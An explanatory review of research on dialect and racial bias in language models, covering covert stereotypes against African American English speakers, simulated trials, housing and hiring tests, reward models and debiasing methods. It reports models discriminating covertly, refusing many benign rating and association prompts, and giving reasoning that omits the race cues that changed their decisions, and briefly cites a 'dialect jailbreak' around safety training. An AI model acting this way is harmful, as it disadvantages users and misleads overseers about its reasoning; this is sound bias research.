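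The tweets with random errors evoked half as much stereotyping as the AAE tweets, although they were much harder for the models to predict. Part of the AAE result could therefore be a reaction to non-standard writing in general. Hofmann and colleagues suggest instead that the tweets with random errors evoked stereotypes because such errors sometimes imitate AAE, for instance by deleting "is". A further test supports this explanation, since the phrase "he am going", an error that does not occur in AAE, evoked no stereotypes.

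The models differed in ways the averages don't show. RoBERTa's result for Indian English (0.046) was almost as strong as its result for AAE (0.053), and T5's result for the AAE stories was not statistically significant. These tests did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the evidence that the bias is specific to AAE comes only from the older models.

The SAE translations also have flaws. One turns "I'm finna go to sleep" into "I am finally going to sleep", though "finna" means "about to". Another replaces a reclaimed slur in the AAE tweet with "a guy", so the pairs differ in more than grammar. To isolate the grammar, the researchers tested eight features of AAE in very short phrases, such as "she be drinking" against "she's usually drinking". All eight evoked the stereotypes. Habitual "be" had the strongest effect (0.111) and the missing ending in "she sing" the weakest (0.013). "Finna" scored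 0.070, about twice as much as "fixin to" (0.033), a Southern expression with the same meaning. Slurs and poor translations may have inflated the results for tweets, but they can't explain the results for these short phrases.

### Old stereotypes and old text

The evidence that the models learned their stereotypes from old text is weak, even though the stereotypes match those recorded in 1933. Bias against AAE speakers is therefore not a clear case of bias caused by the date of the training data.

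The 1933 and 1951 lists contain the same five words in a different order. Suppose a model ranks "lazy" first, "ignorant" second, "stupid" third, "musical" twentieth and "religious" thirtieth. Its agreement score would be 0.79 with the 1933 list and 0.51 with the 1951 list. The scores differ only because people in 1951 put "musical" first. A closer match with the 1933 list is therefore weak evidence of the decade in which the training text was written.

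Another possible explanation for the larger gap between 1933 and 2012 is that the models linked AAE with insults of every kind. Across the 37 adjectives, the less favourable a word was, the more strongly the models linked it with AAE (a correlation of −0.64). People's ratings in 2012 showed no such pattern. Three of the five words from 1933 are harsh insults, while the 2012 list has only the milder "loud" and "aggressive". A model that ranked words only by how insulting they were would therefore match 1933 better than 2012, even if all its training text were recent. The models also left out most of what was positive in the old stereotype. "Musical" and "religious" were on the 1933 list, but neither is among the top five covert words for any of the five models.

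GPT-4's match with the 1933 list is doubtful. OpenAI's interface did not provide enough probabilities to calculate an agreement score. Of the model's five covert words, one ("ignorant") is on the 1933 list and two ("loud" and "aggressive") are on the 2012 list.

Models probably learned these old stereotypes mainly from recent text that repeats them, rather than from text written in the 1930s. C4 and similar corpora consist mainly of web pages, most of which people wrote decades after the civil rights movement. Some pages reproduce older books and articles, but Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from "mock Ebonics", in which people parody AAE online. This is consistent with Deas's study, in which native speakers found that much of the supposed AAE in C4 was probably not written by people who speak it.

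The models' overt stereotypes were closest to those of 2012, although the models learned them from the same corpora as the covert ones. The age of the text alone therefore cannot explain why one model matches two different periods. Hofmann and colleagues think that developers filter out open racism but leave in covert racism because they don't recognise it. If so, filtering is part of the explanation, but the study did not compare models trained with and without filters.

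*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that an SAE text and its dialect version pushed a model's parameters in directions further apart than two unrelated SAE documents did, even though models can recognise that the two versions mean the same thing. In pretraining, a model may therefore learn about AAE largely from the few documents that contain it, including the parodies. But the study examined performance gaps, not stereotypes, so the link to stereotypes is a guess.

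A direct test of whether the age of training text causes the bias would train identical models on text from different periods and probe each one with the same tweets. Hofmann and colleagues compared only models that had already been trained. Until someone runs such a test, the people who write or imitate AAE are a more likely source of the bias than the age of the text.

### Jobs

Hofmann and colleagues used the same method to measure how models associate speakers with 84 occupations. The average association score was −0.046, so occupations were about 4% less likely to follow an AAE text than an SAE one. Cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian were among the jobs most associated with AAE, while psychologist, professor and economist were among those most associated with SAE.

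The researchers then compared these scores with prestige ratings from 1 to 9 in a US survey. Jobs with association scores 0.1 higher had prestige ratings about 0.8 points lower on average. The association with AAE explained 19% of the variation in prestige, so many jobs did not fit the pattern.

The job prestige result was much weaker for GPT-3.5, which showed only a slight tendency in the same direction. The tendency was not statistically significant (p = 0.3), partly because the model linked AAE strongly with music and entertainment. GPT-4 did not provide enough probabilities for the comparison. The evidence on job prestige therefore comes almost entirely from older models that employers are unlikely to use to screen applicants now.

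### Hypothetical trials

The study's best-known results come from hypothetical trials. In one version, the prompt presents a tweet as the statement of a man accused of a crime and ends with "He should be". The researchers compared the probabilities of "acquitted" and "convicted" as the next word. In another, the defendant has committed first-degree murder, and they compared "life" and "death".

| Model | Convictions, AAE | Convictions, SAE | Death sentences, AAE | Death sentences, SAE |
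|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 55.8% | 56.0% | 45.7% | 35.6% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 82.1% | 77.7% | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 63.3% | 44.2% | 42.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All versions tested | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Seven of the eight versions tested on verdicts convicted AAE speakers significantly more often. T5 could not be tested because its vocabulary lacks the two words the test requires. The death-sentence results were less consistent. Eight of 12 versions sentenced AAE speakers to death significantly more often, two showed no clear difference, and two small models did the opposite. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had large gaps in convictions, so the conviction result, unlike the one about jobs, extends to models trained with human feedback.

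Models may give one of the two words a higher probability regardless of the statement, so the researchers divided each word's probability after the statement by its probability without one. The word with the higher ratio counts as the verdict. Suppose a model gives "acquitted" a probability of 0.08 and "convicted" 0.02 without a statement, and 0.06 and 0.018 with one. "Acquitted" has fallen to 75% of its earlier value and "convicted" to 90%, so the trial counts as a conviction, although "acquitted" is still more than three times as likely. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a model would convict anyone, and only the difference between AAE and SAE is informative.

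The tweets also have nothing to do with any crime, and the models saw no other evidence. Hofmann and colleagues designed the trials this way to isolate the effect of dialect, and they oppose using language models for such decisions. In a real case, strong evidence might outweigh dialect, or dialect might affect how a model interprets the evidence, and the trials cannot show which is more likely. The trials also differ from actual sentencing in that the models tended to choose death more often when the murderer was a woman, though women make up only a small fraction of people on death row.

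Tweets are also a narrow sample of AAE because they are short and informal, and those in Blodgett's collection date from 2013. Many AAE speakers never write like this, and those who do may switch to SAE in a job application or a witness statement. The results apply most directly to systems that read applicants' social media posts, which some employers already analyse automatically. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Kalluri argues that policymakers should consider banning the use of language models in hiring, academic assessment and legal decisions.

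### Model size and human feedback

Larger models were better at predicting AAE text, but their covert stereotypes were stronger. The three larger versions of T5 had stereotype strengths of 0.074, 0.073 and 0.113, from smallest to largest. This may be because a model has to recognise a dialect before it can link it with a stereotype. The smallest T5, which was worst at predicting words, had a mix of positive and negative associations with AAE.

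The trend is less certain for very large models because GPT-3.5 was the only one tested, and it differed from the smaller models in training as well as size. Either difference could explain its high score of 0.187.

Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without it. They measured stereotype strength and, on a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of each model's top five words.

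| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Overt favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Covert favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt words changed from "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy" to "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". The covert words remained insults, and neither covert measure changed significantly. (The version in *Nature* omits the minus sign from GPT-3's overt favourability, but the preprint has it, and it fits the reported significance test better.)

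Human feedback may have affected covert bias even though the measured change wasn't significant, since each average covers only nine prompts. A rough 95% range for the change in covert favourability is −0.32 to 0.55. Even the top of that range is less than half of the 1.27-point improvement in overt favourability, so the training clearly improved overt favourability much more than covert favourability.

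Human feedback alone may not have caused the improvement in overt stereotypes. OpenAI built this version of GPT-3.5 on a newer base model that was also trained on computer code, so the two models differ in pretraining as well. The comparison also does not support the idea that human feedback makes covert bias worse. The gap between overt and covert bias widened because the overt stereotypes became more favorable.

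### Housing judgments in newer models

The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old, but more recent ones also treat SAE as the norm. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight, instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models preferred to continue a text in SAE even when it began in AAE. This can erase a user's dialect, but it doesn't show that the models judge its speakers negatively.

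Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tested such judgments in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, which won a best paper award at the AIES conference in October 2026. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how strongly ten open-weight models linked each version with words such as "trustworthy" or "shady".

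AAE and SAE differ both in the race people associate with them and in prestige, so earlier work that compared only these two could not separate the effects. The two Nigerian varieties help address this because both have mostly Black speakers, but Nigerian Standard English has more prestige than Nigerian Pidgin. If models reacted only to race, they should mark down both varieties. If they reacted only to prestige, they should rate Nigerian Pidgin lower than Nigerian Standard English.

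The researchers had the models judge the speakers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates to check whether bias grows as the relationship becomes more personal. Abdullah told Smith in an interview (*Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, 2026) that the team chose housing partly because telephone tests had already documented this kind of discrimination by landlords.

Abdullah and Orji found that the models linked the dialects with different stereotypes, which extends the evidence to newer models and to a decision that landlords might automate. The study produced more than 500,000 scores from 260 sentence groups in four varieties, ten models and three settings. That makes 31,200 combinations, with about 16 scores each. The number of sentence groups is therefore a better guide than the number of scores to how well the results would hold for other sentences.

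Abdullah told Smith that the bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words, and that ordinary tests of its answers will not detect it. A landlord who asks for a written assessment sees only the answer, so a small shift in the probabilities may never affect a tenant. But in a system that ranks thousands of applicants by score, the same shift could consistently disadvantage some of them.

### Stated identity and dialect

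In *Dialect vs Demographics*, a test of two newer open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, stating the user's race did more harm than dialect did. The models completed sentence openings taken from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the instruction was in AAE, Singapore English or SAE, with no stated identity. The experiment produced more than 24,000 responses.

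Qwen never refused to answer. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be Black than when he claimed to be white. Nearly all of the refusals were "soft" ones, such as a request for the full prompt. With about 2,200 openings in each condition, the soft refusals work out as follows:

| Prompt | Soft refusals | Share of openings |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 | 29% |
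| Instruction in AAE | 116 | 5% |
| Instruction in SAE, no identity stated | 95 | 4% |
| Instruction in Singapore English | 16 | 1% |

The paper describes the low refusal rate for AAE as a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety training. The counts do not support this for AAE, because an SAE instruction without any statement of identity led to slightly fewer refusals than the AAE one. Most of the drop therefore came from leaving out the statement of identity. Only the result for Singapore English suggests that dialect itself reduced refusals.

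The tone of the responses differed very little between AAE and SAE instructions. The researchers used a classifier to rate how negative each response was towards the people it described, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the rating of the original Wikipedia text. The result was 0.006 higher for AAE. With so many responses, even a difference too small for a user to notice can be statistically significant.

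This result partly conflicts with Hofmann's findings but doesn't refute them, because the tasks were different. Gemma was completing an encyclopedia sentence for the user, while Hofmann's models were describing the user's character or making decisions about him. A model can help someone well with a task and still rate him poorly as a tenant. The AAE condition is also weak, because it used a single artificial instruction beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" and left the sentence openings in SAE. A native speaker's own questions might produce a different result.

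### Accents in speech

Models that accept audio can be tested with something closer to the original matched-guise technique. Schlosser (2026) reported in *Accent bias* that models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers in interviews and tests in a University of Washington study. All the speakers read the same script, so what they said cannot explain the difference. But voices can also differ in pitch, speed and recording quality. The original technique avoids this problem by having one person record both versions.

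Other studies suggest that the effect of accent depends on the task. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that accent made hardly any difference to how accurately models answered spoken questions. One model's accuracy in English ranged from 78.75% to 80.5% across American, British and Indian voices. In *VIBE* (2026), which used recordings of real speakers, accent affected the models' responses most when they gave advice and least when they reviewed job candidates. On one set of recordings, the average bias score was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate reviews. These scores fit poorly with the University of Washington result, although the two studies used different scoring methods and accents.

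The scoring method can also determine whether researchers find a bias. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), rating responses one at a time from 1 to 5 showed only weak differences between accents, partly because so many responses received a 3. The differences were clearer when the judge had to choose the more helpful of two responses. Responses to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of these comparisons and lost overall to those for every other accent. The models remained equally polite, with 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness ending in a tie, so a user with a disfavoured accent might get less useful advice without noticing. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found larger gaps for written AAE when models compared two texts directly.

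These results all concern national or foreign accents, so they are only indirect evidence about AAE. Judgements of speech could affect AAE speakers more than judgements of writing, because someone who writes a job application in SAE may still have an accent that listeners recognise as Black. Hofmann and colleagues point out that matched-guise probing could in principle also work on speech models. Recordings would capture pronunciation more directly than text, although spelling on social media already reflects much of how people speak. Researchers could use the recordings to study regional variants of AAE.

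## What training after pretraining corrects and what it leaves

Human feedback seems to have made GPT-3.5's descriptions of Black people much more favorable than GPT-3's, but it barely changed how the model judged speakers of African American English. The way developers use people's opinions in training may partly explain the difference.

### How a reward model steers a language model

The reward model is the part of human-feedback training that scores the language model's replies. To train it, developers show annotators two replies to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The scores r_A and r_B imply a probability that a person would prefer reply A:

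P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices annotators made.

Further training then makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of reply that the reward model scores highly. Even a slight preference in the reward model can matter, because training applies it to every reply. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a score for each reply, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the reply is than it was before this training.

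Both methods mainly correct what annotators notice. An annotator comparing two replies will reject one that insults Black people, but few comparisons would reveal that a model is slightly more likely to call a person lazy because of how he writes.

Reward models can also add bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 popular reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They used grammar and spelling rules to translate the texts into AAE, then checked whether each model still gave the preferred reply the higher score. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 89% on the SAE originals and was on average 4 percentage points lower on the AAE versions. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured a reply that supplied a number when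 the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also scored SAE replies higher than AAE replies to the same prompt, even when the prompt was in AAE. The size of this preference was measured with Cohen's d, calculated here as the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The preference ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 after AAE prompts and from 0.39 to 0.96 after SAE prompts, so the user's dialect made little difference. A language model trained on these scores would learn to answer everyone in SAE.

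The rule-based translations weaken this evidence. AAE-speaking students rated the output of the spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated reply contained the word "uploat". Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts in which the AAE came from people. Nine models scored the AAE versions higher, six scored the SAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. But those texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, a format reward models rarely receive, so this result does not rule out a bias against AAE. The models may be penalizing either AAE itself or awkward text.

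A reply in SAE is not always harmful. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that wrote in AAE as less trustworthy than one that wrote in SAE. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because training could then teach a model to be less helpful or less safe when someone writes in AAE. The annotators' comparisons contain very little AAE, which likely contributes to this loss.

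### Ratings of single tweets and pairs

Post-trained models still rate AAE tweets worse than SAE tweets with the same meaning. Kondapally and colleagues, in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, adapted matched-guise probing by asking for ratings instead of measuring the probabilities of words. They used the 2,019 pairs of tweets from Hofmann's study and three models: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one they call GPT-4.0-mini, presumably GPT-4o mini. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, arranged as six opposites:

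- intelligence and stupidity
- calmness and aggression
- sophistication and unsophistication
- politeness and rudeness
- articulation and incoherence
- determination and laziness

The models repeated each rating five times, and the most frequent score counted.

When the models rated one tweet at a time, they generally gave SAE tweets higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. Most differences were small or moderate. Articulation had a Cohen's d of 0.59 to 0.69 in all three models, while determination stayed below 0.2.

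The gaps mostly grew when the models saw both versions together. DeepSeek's average effect size rose by 52%, and the number of traits with a d above 0.5 went from 8 to 11. These are some of the average ratings from the side-by-side test:

| Trait | Llama, SAE | Llama, AAE | GPT, SAE | GPT, AAE | DeepSeek, SAE | DeepSeek, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.01 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 2.82 | 2.89 | 2.30 |
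| Articulation | 3.84 | 3.03 | 3.51 | 2.87 | 3.31 | 1.83 |
| Determination | 3.01 | 2.79 | 3.48 | 3.20 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| Laziness | 1.43 | 1.72 | 1.76 | 2.14 | 2.12 | 3.02 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 | 3.14 | 2.80 | 2.22 | 1.84 | 3.24 |

GPT's incoherence scores show the opposite pattern, but this may be a misprint, because according to the paper's text, the model gave SAE lower scores on bad traits.

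This matters for hiring, where a system often has to rank applicants. But the comparison may not be the only reason the gaps grew. The single-tweet prompt was a question about the tweet's content only, while the side-by-side prompt was a request to score "Person 1" and "Person 2", which invites a judgement of the writer. Llama also refused about 40% of the single-tweet prompts and only 11% of the paired ones, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. Two other versions of Llama showed smaller side-by-side gaps.

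Some of the gap in articulation and incoherence ratings may also be a reaction to spelling. One AAE tweet ends "its about to go down nite nite", and its SAE version adds punctuation and writes "Night night". A rater could reasonably call the SAE version more polished. But spelling is a poor reason to call an author lazier, and DeepSeek rated the AAE tweets almost a full point higher for laziness.

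In a further test, the prompt stated which dialect each tweet was in. For single tweets, the gaps stayed about the same overall but shrank for Llama and DeepSeek. For pairs, they widened for DeepSeek and GPT. Kondapally and colleagues conclude that safety training has not solved overt bias, whereas Hofmann found that newer models were biased covertly but not overtly. These results could both be right, because the labels differed. Hofmann's prompts named Black people, whom post-training has taught models to describe favourably, while a label such as "AAVE" names a dialect, and models may have had no comparable training on dialects.

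### Training a model to give equal scores

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the covert bias from Llama. They trained the model to give both versions of each tweet the score it had given the SAE version on its own. They chose the SAE score because it was usually more favourable. The training took an hour because it adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

The extra training only partly worked. In the paper's fullest account, effect sizes for single tweets fell for half of the 12 traits, including laziness and incoherence, but rose for others, including intelligence and articulation. For pairs of tweets, they fell for four traits and rose for eight. But the paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, so the results for individual traits are uncertain. Llama's ratings were also inconsistent. Before the extra training, it gave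 the same score in all five runs to at most 27% of tweets on any trait.

The training examples were single tweets, which may explain why the benefit did not carry over to pairs. The model learned to give particular scores to particular kinds of input, but the training did not force it to drop the association between AAE and incoherence. Telling the model not to let dialect influence its ratings sometimes worked better than the training, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

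### Adjusting activations to match the user's dialect

Developers can also intervene while a model is running. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. Adding a suitable list of numbers to the activations can change the model's behaviour without changing its parameters.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applies this method, known as activation steering, to the six models' preference for SAE. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Several negatives used together, as in "ain't nobody", triggered the preference most strongly. The tests measured which continuation a model preferred, not whether it edited a user's text, so the title uses "correct" loosely.

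The study used 17,479 AAE tweets with SAE translations written by a Gemini model. Using machine translations may exaggerate the preference, since machine-written text tends to be easy for language models to predict. Dialect also affected how the models classified a tweet's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. The label differed between the AAE and SAE versions for 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. After a check designed to exclude translation errors, the range was still 13% to 48%.

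To find the steering direction, the researchers ran 7,000 pairs through each model and averaged the difference between the AAE and SAE activations at every layer. They then had to find out which layers mattered. They scrambled the model's input at the words that marked a sentence as AAE, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and chose the four layers where this did most to bring back a preference for AAE continuations. At each of those layers, steering changes the activations h to

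h′ = h + βwv

where v is the direction from SAE to AAE, w is larger for layers that had more effect, and β sets the overall strength.

| Model | Chose AAE after AAE text, before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 65.4% |

Steering raised the figures by 18 to 24 percentage points, while extra training on continuations in the matching dialect raised them by 6 to 12. The models' choices after SAE text hardly changed. Three native AAE speakers compared steered and ordinary continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the ordinary one 10%. They also found the ordinary continuations exaggerated more often (35% against 5%).

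The baseline figures are not fully reliable. In an earlier test on the same collection of tweets, unsteered Gemma-3 chose African American English (AAE) after AAE text 63.4% of the time, more often than the steered model did in the later test. The two tests used different samples, but results from samples of the same collection should not normally differ by 20 points.

Steering also left much of the problem in place, with the sentiment label still depending on dialect for 14% to 37% of pairs. The study did not test how models judge AAE speakers, and a model that writes more AAE may not judge them more favourably. Pushing a model's activations towards AAE while it assesses an applicant could even strengthen the stereotypes it associates with the dialect. It would therefore be safer to use steering only for writing tasks, and to let users choose it.

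### Extra reasoning behind acceptable answers

The work a model does to reach an answer may follow stereotypes even when the answer is acceptable. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for this in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People are usually slower when the rules pair women with careers and men with family than when the pairings are reversed.

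In this study, researchers gave a model lists of names and words, an instruction such as "always categorize men as related to family", and a name to sort. They then counted the tokens, or pieces of words, in its reasoning. In their illustration, a model uses 64 tokens to sort "Steve" into "career" when the rule follows the stereotype, and 192 to sort him into "family" when the rule goes against it. Both answers are correct, so checking only the answers would not reveal the difference.

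OpenAI's o3-mini used significantly more tokens for pairings that went against the usual association in nine of ten tests, and 53% more on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in eight tests, with smaller effects. But the models showed the same pattern for flowers and insects, where the unusual rule paired flowers with unpleasant words, so the longer reasoning may simply be a response to an unusual instruction. Social stereotypes partly shape which pairings seem usual, so token counts do reflect them, but the counts do not show that stereotypes will affect a decision.

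Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite, using more tokens for the stereotyped pairing in all six tests about race and gender. It also refused 2,756 prompts, 84% of them in the stereotyped condition, whereas 85% of o3-mini's 761 refusals came in the condition that went against stereotypes. Lee and Lai plausibly attribute the contrast to differences in safety training, though they could not inspect that training. If they are right, Anthropic's post-training made Claude less likely to go along with stereotypes, and OpenAI's made o3-mini less likely to contradict them.

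The length of a model's reasoning also does not reliably show how it reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the reasoning barely reduced performance. Still, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason before answering reduced their bias on association tests by up to 91% in some settings, although the effect varied between models and topics.

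### Names on résumés

Post-trained models do not always favour the groups that older prejudices favoured, and tests of hiring decisions show this most clearly. These tests follow the design of a 2004 field experiment in which economists sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than otherwise similar résumés with names common among Black Americans.

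Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a similar pattern in three embedding models, which are language models that convert each text into a list of numbers. A screening system can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in every test. A name's frequency in training text also affected selection, which suggests that pretraining is one source of the bias.

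Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 chat models instead. They made 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. A positive gap in this table means that the model said yes more often to white applicants, or to men:

| Model | Release | White minus Black, percentage points | Men minus women, percentage points |
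|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | 0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

*Not significantly different from zero.

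Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black applicants, and none significantly favoured white ones. The gaps are small, but so are those among human recruiters. A recent field experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white applicants. The claim that the bias reversed between generations rests on a single older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which did little screening because it approved 91% of applicants.

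*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps in the same direction. With simple prompts that included a warning against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompt also described a real company and its culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, Black and female candidates had an advantage of up to 12 percentage points.

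Comparing groups with each other can also miss an effect that all of them share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested résumés with and without names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, while other models gave named résumés higher scores.

### Why the hiring tests disagree

The type of model is one reason. An embedding model measures how similar two texts are, and a name is part of the text. It makes no explicit decision about the applicant, so training that teaches a chatbot to avoid discrimination has less to act on. Embedding models can also be unstable in general. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that these models could be as sensitive to changes unrelated to race or gender as to changes in those traits.

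Prompts also affect bias, in ways that are hard to predict. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash read a description of Meta and answered only yes or no, they favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back. The gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description, which they had suspected was the cause. All their prompts warned against discrimination, which may have led the models to overcorrect. Gao and colleagues used no such warning and found smaller gaps.

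Post-training most likely explains why newer chat models lean towards Black and female candidates, because their pretraining text still contains the old stereotypes and models from many companies shifted in the same direction. But Gao and colleagues did not compare any model before and after post-training. GPT-3.5 had already received human feedback and still favoured white names, so feedback alone does not produce the reversal. Developers may have changed what they rewarded, or newer pretraining text may have contributed.

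These results are consistent with the findings on dialect, because names and dialects are different cues. A current model might slightly favour an applicant called Lakisha and still rate her lower if her cover letter contains AAE. The name tests used identical profiles within each pair, so they could not detect this.

### Corrections that need no new pretraining

Developers can correct some kinds of unfair treatment very well without pretraining a model again, especially when they can state exactly what should not affect a decision. Karvonen and Marks did this for names by editing activations. At each layer, they found the direction u that separated prompts about Black and white people, and the midpoint b between the two groups along it. They then changed every activation v to

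v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the two groups average 2 and 6 along this direction. The edit sets every input's value along it to 4, so the later layers can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The same edit was made for gender. Gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others.

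Models had also favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory. Removing names would not correct this bias, but the edit largely eliminated it, even though the edit was built from other prompts about race. The edit must therefore have affected something more general than a list of names.

An employer who reaches a commercial model through its developer's interface cannot make this edit. No one can rely on a model's stated reasoning to reveal the problem, either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning. Employers can still run the same résumés under different names with their actual prompts.

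Dialect is harder to correct, because a model has to recognise AAE to understand it. Reward models might become more accurate on AAE if its speakers compared replies to prompts in their own dialect, and no one would need to rebuild the pretraining corpus. Removing the negative judgements is a separate task, and equal-score training has not done it reliably. Researchers could try the midpoint edit on the direction that separates AAE from SAE and then repeat the side-by-side ratings. If the scores became equal, they would also need to check that the model still understood what AAE speakers were asking.

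## A news tagger trained on The New York Times of 1987 to 2007

Outsiders rarely know how old a model's training text is, so it is hard for them to tell whether the text's age causes a particular bias. A news tagger built from the archive of *The New York Times* is an exception, because all its labelled examples were published between 1987 and 2007. Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) investigated the tagger in *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* after noticing that one of its topics for news stories was "blacks", a term that now sounds dated and distancing.

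The archive contains about 1.8 million articles, which the newspaper's staff labelled by topic. The tagger uses the 600 most common labels. It converts the words of a new article into lists of numbers, then calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each label. The research tool that used the tagger displayed labels that scored above 0.2, so a story could have several labels or none. Like a toxicity detector, the tagger combines a part pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text with a part trained on labelled examples, though it cannot write text as GPT-3 can.

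### Word vectors

The lists of numbers are called word vectors. Google researchers had made this tagger's vectors from about 100 billion words of Google News text, using a program that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Each word has a single vector of 300 numbers, whatever sentence it appears in.

The differences between vectors also carry meaning. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "man" at (2, 1), "woman" at (2, 5) and "king" at (8, 1). The step from "man" to "woman" adds 4 to the second number, and the same step from "king" leads to (8, 5), where we hope to find "queen". In the real Google News vectors, this step does lead from "king" to "queen", but Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that it also leads from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

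They then used a program to search the vectors for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten US crowd workers to judge each of 150 pairs. For 29 of the pairs, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", at least half the workers thought the pair reflected a gender stereotype. Such associations can arise even if nobody states the stereotype. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female", because the vector reflects all the contexts in which "nurse" appears.

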